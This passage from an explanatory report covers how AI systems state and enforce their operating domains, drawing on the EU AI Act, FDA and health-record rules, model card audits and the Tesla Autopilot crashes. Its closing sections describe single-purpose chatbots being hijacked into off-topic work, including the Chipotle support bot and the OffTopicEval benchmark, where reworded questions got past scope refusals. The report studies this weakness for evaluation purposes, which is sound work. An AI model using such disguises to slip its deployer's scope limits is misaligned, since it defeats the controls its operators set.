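The Act also gives developers a reason to write exclusions. Under Article 25, a customer who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a text summariser to rank job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider. The original developer must then help with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. A developer could therefore avoid a lot of work by copying one blanket sentence into every manual, though that sentence would give users no information about where the system fails.

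### Medical devices and hospital software in the United States

FDA's rules already bind the makers of medical devices, including software. Section 801.4 of its device regulations defines intended use by the "objective intent" of those responsible for the labelling. FDA can infer it from labels, advertisements, spoken statements and the device's design, so a company can't print a narrow purpose on the label and advertise a wider one. But a company's knowledge that doctors use its device in an unapproved way is not enough on its own to make that an intended use.

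The labelling of a prescription device must include the hazards, contraindications and precautions that a practitioner needs to know to use it safely for its intended purpose. This requirement covers dangers within the intended use better than it covers similar uses outside it, which the manufacturer may not mention.

US device law partly remedies that. Many devices reach the market because FDA finds them equivalent to an existing device. When it does so, FDA may require the label to include information about a use the manufacturer didn't propose, provided it finds that people are reasonably likely to use the device that way and that doing so could cause harm. Suppose a company submits software that finds fractures in X-rays of adults. Emergency departments also treat children, whose growth plates can look like fractures. FDA could require a statement about children on the label even if the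 company preferred not to mention them. The reason for naming similar domains is much the same.

In late 2023, the US health department finalised a separate rule for predictive tools in electronic health records, as part of a package known as HTI-1. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that developers of certified record software must disclose 31 "source attributes" describing how they built, validated and maintain each tool. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty applies when a developer supplies the tool as part of its certified software. A hospital that builds its own model is therefore outside this duty.

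HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists intended use and out-of-scope use among the attributes, and gives 31 December 2024 as the deadline. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. The rule calls the second attribute "cautioned out-of-scope use", which covers tasks, situations or populations where the developer cautions against using the tool, as well as known risks, inappropriate settings and known limitations.

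Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the rule applies to any technology that supports decisions with algorithms or models of a certain kind. A sepsis score is a typical example. A useful entry for the second Epic sepsis model would state that the model needs an early blood count and warn hospitals not to copy each other's alert thresholds.

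This requirement may soon be removed. In ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the office that runs the certification programme proposes a rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card requirements. The rule would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, including the one for predictive tools. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the predictive tools revision would apply as soon as a final rule takes effect, while some other changes would not apply until January 2027.

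The agency's reasons are that the model cards have no demonstrated clinical utility and that the White House wants less AI regulation, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The first reason deserves some weight, but the full duty had applied for only about a year when the agency proposed to drop it, which is little time to measure an effect on patients. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the requirements to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal. The Regulatory Review still described HTI-5 as a proposed rule in August 2026, so the out-of-scope field was still legally required then.

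| Source of the duty | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards, datasheets, FactSheets | Nobody, unless a contract or website requires it | Voluntary |
| Fraunhofer catalog | Developers who choose this assessment | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA intended use and labelling | Makers of medical devices | Binding now |
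| HTI-1 source attributes | Developers of certified health-record software | Binding, with removal proposed |

The bird app falls under none of the binding duties, and neither do most other AI systems whose mistakes are merely annoying.

### A completed domain statement

The table shows a domain statement for the highway software, with invented numbers, next to a vague version like those in brochures.

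| Field | Specific version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, 1 October 2026. Retraining cancels all claims below | "The latest software" |
| Task | Stay in lane, keep a safe distance and brake for obstacles while a licensed driver watches the road. No lane changes | "Takes the stress out of driving" |
| Vehicle | Listed car models up to 3,500 kg when loaded, all able to brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road | "Compatible vehicles" |
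| Conditions | Motorway with a barrier between directions, up to 120 km/h, dry road, daylight, visibility of at least 300 m | "Highways in good weather" |
| Supported input | Images from the original front camera, mounted 1.35 to 1.45 m above the road | "Advanced camera technology" |
| Unsupported input | Images from a dirty, moved or replaced camera; temporary lane markings | "Performance may vary" |
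| Tested and found to fail | Roadworks (18 failures in 120 trials) | None given |
| Unintended domains | Trucks: untested and expected to fail, because a loaded truck would brake too late. Cars with trailers, city streets and night driving: untested | "Not for all situations" |
| Forbidden | Use without a licensed driver in the driver's seat | "Use responsibly" |
| Evidence | Dry road: 2 failures in 1,200 random minutes, upper limit 0.5% per minute. Wet road: 1 failure in 300 minutes, too little evidence for the required limit of 1% | "Extensively tested" |
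| Action at the boundary | The car checks its speed, location, the time, rain and the trailer socket. At a limit, it sounds a warning and the driver takes over. If the driver doesn't respond within 4 seconds, it stops in its lane with hazard lights on | "The driver is responsible at all times" |
| Anything not listed | Unsupported | None given |

The developer's original ODD included wet roads, but the statement leaves them out until more tests support the claim.

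A haulage firm that reads the vague version can't tell whether its trucks are "compatible vehicles". The specific version rules them out and explains why, so the firm knows that fitting the camera at the right height wouldn't be enough. A car owner who tows a caravan learns that nobody has tested the combination.

The vague version also hides how often the software fails, because "extensively tested" could equally describe software a thousand times more reliable. An upper limit of 0.5% per minute allows roughly one failure in every 200 minutes of driving, which is why the driver has to keep watching the road.

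The vague entry about responsibility assigns blame without giving the driver anything to do. The specific one describes the warning and how long the driver has to react. It also lists what the car checks, so a driver can work out that the car won't detect a dirty lens.

Mitchell and colleagues' list of model card sections has no field for such actions. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) covers them in a different setting. Under that framework, people who use AI to produce teaching material or research should deliver the result with a "validity-domain statement" and a separate rule for failures. Separating the two makes sense for the car software as well, because a driver needs to find the emergency instructions without reading the test results.

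### What audits of published documentation found

In October 2022, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a model card (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, *What's documented in AI?*, 2024). The paper gives this share as 44.2%, although its counts work out at about 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations. The share with a limitations section was higher, at 39%, among the 100 most downloaded models.

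A section on limitations or uses may not contain a usable limit. Only 30.1% of the limitations sections, or about 5% of all the cards, discussed weaknesses in the data, such as bias or poor coverage. Of the sections on uses, 58.2% described what the model was for, about seven times the 8.1% that described misuse or out-of-scope use.

These percentages are probably too low. Liang and colleagues used keywords to find the sections and an automatic method to sort sentences into topics. The same method found test results in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, although one would expect nearly all of them to have some. But missed sentences alone could explain the large gap between purposes and exclusions only if the method missed exclusions far more often than purposes.

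A more recent audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), examined 100 Hugging Face model cards, covering various types and sizes of model. More than 90% described the model's architecture and how its developers measured performance, and roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. Even if the 100 cards were a random sample, the share of all Hugging Face cards that mention out-of-scope uses could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

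Documentation may have improved between the two audits, but their results aren't directly comparable. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including those for thousands of obscure models, while the later audit looked at a small, varied group.

*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) examined what out-of-scope statements contain. Some describe a real limit, such as a warning that developers didn't train a model to represent people or events truthfully. Others exclude use in safety-critical systems or any commercial product. The model card for the language model Falcon-180B lists "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. This is sensible advice for any model, so users still have to find out where Falcon-180B fails.

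If such a sentence counts as an out-of-scope statement, at most 60% of the cards in the later audit contain a useful one. To measure usefulness, auditors could give readers a few specific cases, such as a photograph taken at dusk, and count how often two readers of the same card agree on whether the developer supports them.

### Why developers leave limits out

The most obvious explanation is the effort involved. Arnold and colleagues admit that filling in a FactSheet can be laborious, and Gebru and colleagues expect that creating datasheets will always take time. Liang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study which found that limitations and uses are the hardest sections of a model card to write.

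Writing a card doesn't take long, however. One of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in an average of 40 minutes each. At that speed, writing cards for all the models without one would have taken about 28,600 hours, or 1.4 hours for each of the 20,455 accounts on the site. Testing takes far more resources, which is a good explanation for missing test results but a poor one for developers not stating that a model is untested.

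Liability may matter more. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risks. When they tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together. On advice from lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

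A written limit can help or hurt a company in court. If the car company warns drivers about roadworks, it can argue that a driver who crashed there ignored the manual. But the record of 18 failures in 120 trials proves that the company knew about the problem when it sold the car. A cautious lawyer may prefer a general disclaimer, such as "performance may vary", because it offers some of the protection with less of the risk.

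The Hugging Face data fit this explanation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", compared with 11.6% among all models. The owners of popular models have more to lose and are more likely to employ lawyers. They may also just reuse a company template.

Developers also have a marketing reason to stay silent, since a company that lists its weaknesses may lose customers to one that doesn't. Arnold and colleagues instead expect customers to reward suppliers who publish. They hope FactSheets will prevent a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and good suppliers can't charge for quality.

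Suppose three companies sell bird apps with error rates at dusk of 2%, 5% and 10%, and none publishes its rate. A buyer who knows only the average expects 5.7% from each. The best company gains by publishing its 2%. Buyers then expect an average of 7.5% from the other two, so the second company gains by publishing its 5%. Buyers can then infer that the third company's rate is 10%, even if it publishes nothing.

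This works only if buyers can trust the published figures and know that every company has tested its app at dusk. If some companies never tested, the company with the worst result can withhold it, and buyers can't tell that it tested at all. Many buyers also never ask about dusk. A legal duty to distinguish "tested and found to fail" from "untested" would stop companies from passing off a failure as a lack of testing, but neither Article 13 nor the HTI-1 rule clearly requires the distinction.

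There is some evidence that documentation attracts users. After adding the 42 detailed cards, Liang and colleagues compared the models' downloads over three weeks with those of 92 similar models and found a moderate increase. But they tested whole cards, including instructions and examples, so cards that described only the models' strengths might have attracted as many downloads or more.

Developers sometimes leave limits out because they don't know how others will use their work. Gebru and colleagues concede that dataset creators can't anticipate every use or misuse. The problem grows when one developer builds on another's work. Suppose a university publishes photographs of European birds, few of which show young gulls. A company trains a model on the photographs, and a second company puts the model into a camera that counts gull nests on roofs. The university hadn't considered this use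 when it published the photographs, which the camera company has never seen.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that the company selling the final service should collect its suppliers' FactSheets and include them in its own. For the gull camera, this would work only if the university had recorded the number of young gulls in its photographs. It could have done so without foreseeing the camera, because the count describes the photographs, not their use. Developers who can't predict later uses can still publish facts like this, so that people who know the use can work out whether it is supported.

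## Do stated limits keep users and systems inside them?

Drivers rarely consult the manual while driving, so a precise, well-tested and published limit can still have no effect on the road. The best-documented case is Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, which steers within a lane and keeps either a set speed or a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It is a Level 2 system under J3016, so the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over.

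### A limit that only the manual contained

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), killing the driver of the car. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in 2017 that the car's software had not reacted to the truck and was not designed to recognise crossing traffic.

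Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, where this weakness would matter less because vehicles don't normally cross. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions, but the car let the driver use Autopilot there. The NTSB distinguishes hard constraints, which the car enforced, from soft constraints, which Tesla only asked drivers to respect.

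| Limit | What the car did about it |
|---|---|
| Seat belt fastened | Refused to start Autopilot without it |
| Speed | Set a maximum that depended on the road |
| Hands on the wheel at all times | Above 45 mph, warned after 1 to 5 minutes without hands |
| Only highways with entry and exit ramps | Nothing: Autopilot worked wherever the car could detect lane markings |

The car used satellite positioning and map data to work out what kind of road it was on, so it already had most of what it needed to enforce the last limit. But the software classified roads differently from the manual. It classed the crash road as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph there, although the road had no ramps. Autopilot would still have worked at the crash site even if Tesla had switched it off on every "non-preferred" road.

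The check on the driver's hands was weak too. The car detected them by measuring force on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking. In 37 minutes on Autopilot, it detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds. Five minutes could pass before the first warning, and at 74 mph a car covers almost 10 km in that time. A United Nations rule due to take effect in 2018 required a first warning after 15 seconds, or about 500 metres at that speed.

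The NTSB recommended that carmakers build in safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to develop a way to verify that they had. The NTSB didn't put all the blame on the car. The truck driver had a duty to give way, and both drivers had enough time to see each other and prevent the crash.

### Tesla's reply and the regulator's response

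NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that Tesla had let the driver use the system "outside of the environment for which it was designed" (Fortune, 2017). Tesla replied publicly that Autopilot improves safety overall, according to KQED. Even if Autopilot improves safety on average across all roads, its results could be worse on the roads that the manual excludes. Checking this would require comparing driving on those roads with and without Autopilot.

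The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a later lawsuit, records much of what happened next. The NTSB sent its recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond. After the Williston crash, Tesla made the timing of the hands-off warning depend on the type of road, but it didn't block Autopilot on the excluded roads.

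In court, Tesla argued that under J3016, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to switch the system on. This is a fair description of how the standard divides the work of driving, but it leaves open whether a manufacturer should offer the driver a choice that its own manual calls wrong.

NHTSA changed its position. After the Williston crash, it tested the car's crash-avoidance systems and found no defect in their design. NHTSA (2020) replied to the request for a verification method in a letter that, according to Tesla, rejected the recommendations. NHTSA later investigated Autopilot again and concluded that Autopilot's controls did not sufficiently ensure "driver attention and appropriate use". Tesla responded to the preliminary findings with a recall but still didn't restrict Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for.

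NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes since the recall. Without the number of miles driven, this count doesn't show whether the recall reduced the crash rate. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* reports that the United States has no performance standards for partial automation or for systems that monitor the driver.

### A driver who knew he was responsible

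The lawsuit concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot on an undivided two-lane road, a type of road the manual excluded. The car limited its speed to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph while the car kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

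According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and didn't brake. The car had earlier shown McGee a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving and that reacting to stop signs was his job. Although he stated this general rule correctly, he wrongly expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, which was the ability that mattered in his case. The two sides disputed whether he had read the manual.

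The car also had a penalty for inattention, a "strikeout", which cut off Autopilot. McGee received 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to the news report *Benavides v. Tesla*. The jury awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed.

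### Does telling people about limits change what they do?

One response to these crashes is to explain the limits better. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared two ways of doing this for cars with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. The experiment, which DeGuzman and Donmez first published in 2022, tested 62 Canadian drivers online. Half of them had used both features at least five times.

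Each driver watched one of two eight-minute videos. The first listed 20 situations in which the cruise control might not work and 21 for the lane-keeping. The second taught the driver's responsibility instead of a list of limits. It showed only two situations in which the systems might not work, each played twice, once with a driver looking at a phone and crashing, and once with a driver paying attention and taking over in time.

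The drivers also watched 16 real dashcam clips before the video, after it and at least four weeks later. In half of the clips, a driver would have had to take over, and the participants said what they would do. Drivers without experience got better at telling the two kinds of clip apart after either video, and most of the improvement lasted. Experienced drivers didn't improve significantly. Drivers who saw the list of 41 limits judged the clips no better than those who saw the two stories.

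Just after watching the list, drivers were inclined to take over even when they didn't need to, though this had faded by the follow-up. Among those without experience, 44% were less interested in using the features than before, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. That difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

Neither video did much to reduce distraction. Beforehand, 61% of drivers said they would be more likely to do other things at the wheel with the features on than without them, and afterwards about half still said so. In interviews, 31% said they would cut down on distractions, but nine people said they would do other things more often. Two of those who had seen the list said that because they knew where the features fail, they knew where they could safely look away. A developer who publishes a list of exclusions should expect some readers to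 treat everything else as guaranteed.

What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do, so DeGuzman put 40 drivers in a simulator and gave them a second task to distract them. A monitor alerted every driver who looked away from the road for 3 seconds. Fourteen drivers got no training, 13 saw a list of limits and 13 saw the responsibility video.

| Measure | Effect of the responsibility video |
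|---|---|
| Looks of 3 seconds or more at the second task, in ordinary driving | 75% fewer than with no training, 65% fewer than with the list |
| The same, once a hazard was developing | 84% fewer than with no training |
| Moment of taking over | Earlier than in both other groups |
| Whether the driver took over at all | No significant difference |
| Smallest gap to the other vehicle | No significant difference |

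*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), the published version, reports benefits from the responsibility training but not from the limitation training. With 13 people in a group, this doesn't show that lists of limitations are useless. The responsibility training's estimated advantage over the list was 65%, but it could be anywhere from 4% to 87%. Drivers who saw the responsibility video took fewer long looks at the second task but didn't have larger gaps, so it is still an assumption that fewer long looks would lead to fewer crashes.

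The experiments tested whether people pay attention while using a feature, but not whether they leave it off where the manual says they should, which is important for a domain statement. The follow-up gives only a hint about this. Of the 25 drivers who had used such features in the weeks between, three said they had avoided them when they might not work, such as in rain. Three had encountered one of the limits they had learned about. Earlier research that DeGuzman cites found that drivers forget limits they never encounter, which is a reason to show a warning when it becomes relevant instead of once at the start.

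A driver at 120 km/h can use only one instruction at a time. The full list of exclusions is still worth keeping in the documentation, because a haulage firm deciding whether to buy software needs all of them and has time to read them.

### Enforcing a limit

If people don't reliably keep to a written limit, the developer can make the system enforce it. Each way of enforcing the limit depends on the system detecting something, and fails when the system can't detect it.

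| Method | What someone or something has to detect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | That a limit is near, or that the user isn't paying attention | The user ignores it or learns how to silence it |
| Contract terms | A breach, usually from records afterwards | Nobody checks until someone is hurt |
| Limited deployment | Who the customer is and what they plan to do | The customer resells the product or changes the plan |
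| Geofence (a limit on location built into the software) | Position and type of road | The map is wrong, or the limit isn't a place |
| Refusal to start | Conditions at the start | Conditions change during the trip |
| Handover to a person | The limit, early enough, and whether the person is ready | The person is asleep or needs more time |
| Safe stop | The limit, and a safe place to stop | No such place is within reach |

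Warnings and contracts leave the decision with the user. A warning also depends on the system detecting when to give it. In DeGuzman's simulator, the attention monitor missed an average of 39% of the long looks away that should have triggered its first alert. Contract terms bind only the people who accept them, such as a customer who agrees to stay off county roads, and not bystanders beside those roads.

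Limiting deployment takes effect before anyone uses the system. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a public catalog from the AI Standards Lab, lists "Limit deployment scope" among its measures for general-purpose AI, but includes no guidance on when a developer should use them. For the car software, the developer might sell only to makers of the listed car models, so that a haulage firm couldn't buy it. This needs no sensor, but the developer has to know who its customers are.

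A geofence would suit Autopilot's road-type limit well, because road type depends on location. KQED reported that Sumwalt thought carmakers should be able to build one from satellite positioning and maps. A geofence couldn't enforce limits on rain or heavy trailers, and it can also fail where a motorway and an ordinary road run parallel a few metres apart.

Refusing to start is the simplest method and often the most reliable, as with the seat belt. The car software could refuse whenever something is plugged into the trailer socket. This check would not work if the owner left the trailer unplugged, and a check at the start of a journey cannot detect rain that begins an hour later.

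When conditions change during a trip, the system has to give up control safely. Fraunhofer IKS describes two ways to do this, depending on the level of automation. At Level 3, the system can hand control back to the driver, who doesn't have to watch the road but must respond to a request to take over. A Level 4 system can't rely on a driver, so the vehicle slows down and finds a safe place to stop.

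Waiting for the driver and braking both take distance. Suppose the car software sounds its warning at 120 km/h, waits 4 seconds for the driver and then brakes gently at 3 m/s². The car travels 133 metres during the wait and 185 metres while braking, or about 320 metres. In the minimum supported visibility of 300 metres, it would reach unexpected roadworks before it stopped, even if the camera recognised them the moment they came into view. Braking at 8 m/s² would shorten the total to about 200 metres, but with some risk of being hit from behind. The developer could also use a live map of roadworks so that the software warns the driver earlier.

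The stop can itself be dangerous. If the driver at Williston had ignored every warning, Autopilot would have stopped the car in its lane with the hazard lights on. The NTSB expected more advanced systems to leave the lane first. If sudden snow takes a vehicle outside its operational design domain (ODD), the vehicle has to stop in that snow, so the developer has to test the fallback in a wider range of conditions than the system itself.

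The weld software can stop safely by sending a photograph to an inspector, and the bird app can do so by leaving a bird unnamed. Other systems may have no safe way to stop. If a sepsis alarm goes quiet because a patient is outside its domain, a nurse may take the silence to mean that the patient is well, so such a system has to display that it isn't working.

Users can also override enforcement, sometimes for good reasons. A driver must be able to use the accelerator to escape danger, but McGee used it to override the speed limit. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that restricting Autopilot to its domain would not have prevented him from accelerating. But the car could have responded to the override by sounding an alarm and stopping steering after a few seconds, which would have made reaching for a phone harder.

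### Who answers for use outside the domain?

On one view, a clear exclusion makes the user responsible, because the user knows where the car is and chooses to switch the system on, while the manufacturer is not there. Tesla said the Key Largo crash "was caused by a distracted driver", according to Fortune (2025). Undisputed facts support this. McGee admitted that nothing prevented him from avoiding the crash, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. A manufacturers' association has argued that the verdict against Tesla would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless behaviour, according to *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026).

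The opposing view is that a developer who foresees a misuse and can prevent it must do so. Before the Williston report came out, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, argued that driving systems should enforce their own domains "rather than relying on users to do so". One change by the manufacturer reaches every car, whereas a manual works only if every driver follows it on every trip. Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, reports a related argument from plaintiffs' lawyers that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products.

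This second view depends on whether the developer foresaw the misuse and whether it could have prevented it, both of which a court can examine. Both are fairly clear for Autopilot, because by 2019 Tesla had the Williston report and McGee's strikeouts, and its cars could tell one type of road from another. The developer of a bird model that anyone can download may foresee that people will use it in Ohio but has no way to stop them.

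The Florida case gives the second view some support. The judge let the jury decide whether the design was defective. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* (Marquette University Law School) explains that one possible defect was that Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed to handle. McGee admitted that he drove unsafely, but this didn't automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

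Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports that the judge thought the manual's wording seemed unambiguous, but the plaintiffs could still argue that the warnings were inadequate because of their "inaccessibility". Drivers had to find them in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

The verdict is weaker support than its size suggests. According to the law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, the design claim also covered poor monitoring of the driver, so the award doesn't show how much weight the jury gave to the missing road restriction. The punitive damages, more than four fifths of the total, depended on whether Tesla's marketing had suggested abilities that Autopilot lacked. The jury also assigned two thirds of the responsibility to someone other than Tesla, presumably McGee.

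It is also one verdict under one state's law, and it may be overturned. In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to vacate it, citing the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side answers that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

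The EU's AI Act comes closer to a general rule. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add controls for the risks that remain, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Because the article covers foreseeable misuse, a provider that could easily have blocked it would struggle to justify relying on a warning alone. But the duty doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it won't apply directly to cars.

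Developers should not have to prevent every misuse they can. The bird app could use the phone's location to shut itself off in Ohio, but users there would lose correct names for house sparrows to prevent a few wrong diary entries. An on-screen notice is enough in that case. The case for enforcement is strongest when a mistake can injure people who never chose to use the system and the developer can easily detect the misuse, as at Key Largo.

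Enforcing stated limits through the courts could discourage companies from writing them down. The plaintiffs used Tesla's own manual to show where Autopilot wasn't meant to work, so another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to leave such limits out. The law already discourages this to some extent, because failure to warn is a separate claim from defective design. A company that omits a limit it knows about may keep its manual from being used against it, but it could still be sued for failing to warn.

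## Can a general-purpose model have a stated domain?

Tesla could at least name the kind of road Autopilot was designed for, but the developer of a large language model can't list every use because customers keep finding new ones. People use the same model to plan meals, write software and summarise contracts.

The input is just as hard to describe. The simplest coverage check in the Fraunhofer catalog divides a domain into a grid, which took 120 cells for the car software. A language model converts its input into lists of numbers called embeddings, which typically have at least 512 entries each, according to *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024). With only two bands for each entry, the grid would have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, cells, nearly all of them empty. "Foundation models" are general-purpose models that developers can adapt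 to many tasks. Mock and colleagues think it is "practically impossible" to describe the possible input to these models as systematically as an operational design domain (ODD) describes a car's surroundings.

Small changes in wording can also change what a model does. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models instructed to act as single-purpose assistants handled off-topic questions. Meta's Llama-3.3 refused 69.7% of these questions, but only 4.2% after another model reworded them to look relevant. The rewording rarely changed what was being asked, so a list of supported topics would not have predicted the difference.

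Developers and researchers have responded in three ways. Some state a domain for each application instead of for the model, some propose an operational design domain (ODD) for general-purpose models, and some list only forbidden uses and known weaknesses.

### A limit on coin flips

A narrow task can still have a precise limit. Mock and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads a story about a coin and has to say whether the coin ends up heads or tails. The ODD includes only stories with at most two flips.

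Suppose the model has the same small chance e of losing track at each flip, independently of the others. Two mistakes cancel out, because the coin has only two sides. The chance of a correct answer after n flips is therefore

(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) ÷ 2

| Chance of a mistake at each flip | Right after 2 flips | Right after 10 flips | Right after 50 flips | Longest story with at least 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
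| 2% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 56.5% | 2 flips |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 52 flips |
| 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 526 flips |

A developer who requires 95% accuracy would set the limit at two flips for the weakest of these invented models and at 526 for the strongest.

The two-flip limit comes from a 2022 experiment with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers. Current models often do this without being asked, and many can also run a program that counts the flips. They should handle far longer stories, so a limit of two flips would now exclude a lot of input needlessly. A developer would have to measure the new limit for each model.

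Checking a story against the limit can be hard because one verb can describe several flips. "She flipped the coin every morning for a week" describes seven, but software that counts the word "flipped" would find only one and let the story through. A checker that interpreted the sentence correctly would need much the same ability as the model it is checking.

The example also works only because one number captures most of the difficulty. No single number does this for summarising a contract, where the difficulty depends on the length, the language, the cross-references and the reader's purpose.

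### Describing the application instead

Mock and colleagues conclude that a developer can show trustworthiness only for a specific application. The evidence for a general-purpose model would never be complete, because it would have to cover an open-ended number of tasks. To apply the rule of three, a developer would have to run separate trials for each new task.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on the application. Software that detects people must fail far less often when it helps run a driverless train than when it switches on a light at a front door.

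They compare this with ordinary software development. A team that lets a language model write some of its code still tests that code as it would test code written by a person. If the tests cover the program's purpose, the team doesn't need to know everything else the language model can do.

Suppose the company that makes the highway software builds a chatbot to answer owners' questions about the software. The chatbot's domain statement can be short even though the underlying model is general-purpose.

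| Message from an owner | Status | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Can I use the software when I tow a caravan? | Supported | Answer from the manual |
| The same question in Finnish | Untested | Say so and offer a person |
| Why does my brake pedal feel soft? | Unsupported | Send the owner to a garage |
| Can you write a program for my website? | Unsupported | Decline |

The developer can now collect real questions from owners, check the answers against the manual and publish an error rate, without having to describe everything the underlying model can do.

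This approach works less well for a general assistant. Mock and colleagues point out that offering a model to the public as a chatbot already gives it a purpose, though possibly a very broad one. The company that runs such an assistant is also an application developer, and has the same trouble listing the assistant's uses. The company could still make separate claims about common tasks, such as summarising English news articles of up to five pages, and leave everything else unsupported.

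Developers can also build applications on these models so quickly that Mock and colleagues don't expect them always to check the quality. A small business can write a paragraph of instructions in the morning and put a chatbot on its website that afternoon. The instructions define a domain, but perhaps nobody has tested whether the chatbot stays within it.

### Do single-purpose chatbots stay on topic?

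In March 2026, CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* reported that users had got the restaurant chain's support chatbot to answer coding questions, and that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, the developer who made this widely known also showed others how to do the same to other companies' chatbots. CX Foundation considered the incident a minor embarrassment because it didn't involve prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice.

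Lei and colleagues tested the same weakness systematically. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including ones for a bank, a personnel department and scheduling medical appointments. Each set of instructions stated the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't answer, how to resist manipulation and what to say when a question was out of scope.

Each assistant received 50 suitable questions and 3,351 off-topic ones, which were factual multiple-choice questions from a standard general-knowledge test. A language model then disguised each off-topic question to fit the assistant's role. The researchers repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi. They tested 20 models whose weights anyone can download and six that only their developers host. The table shows some of the English results.

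| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
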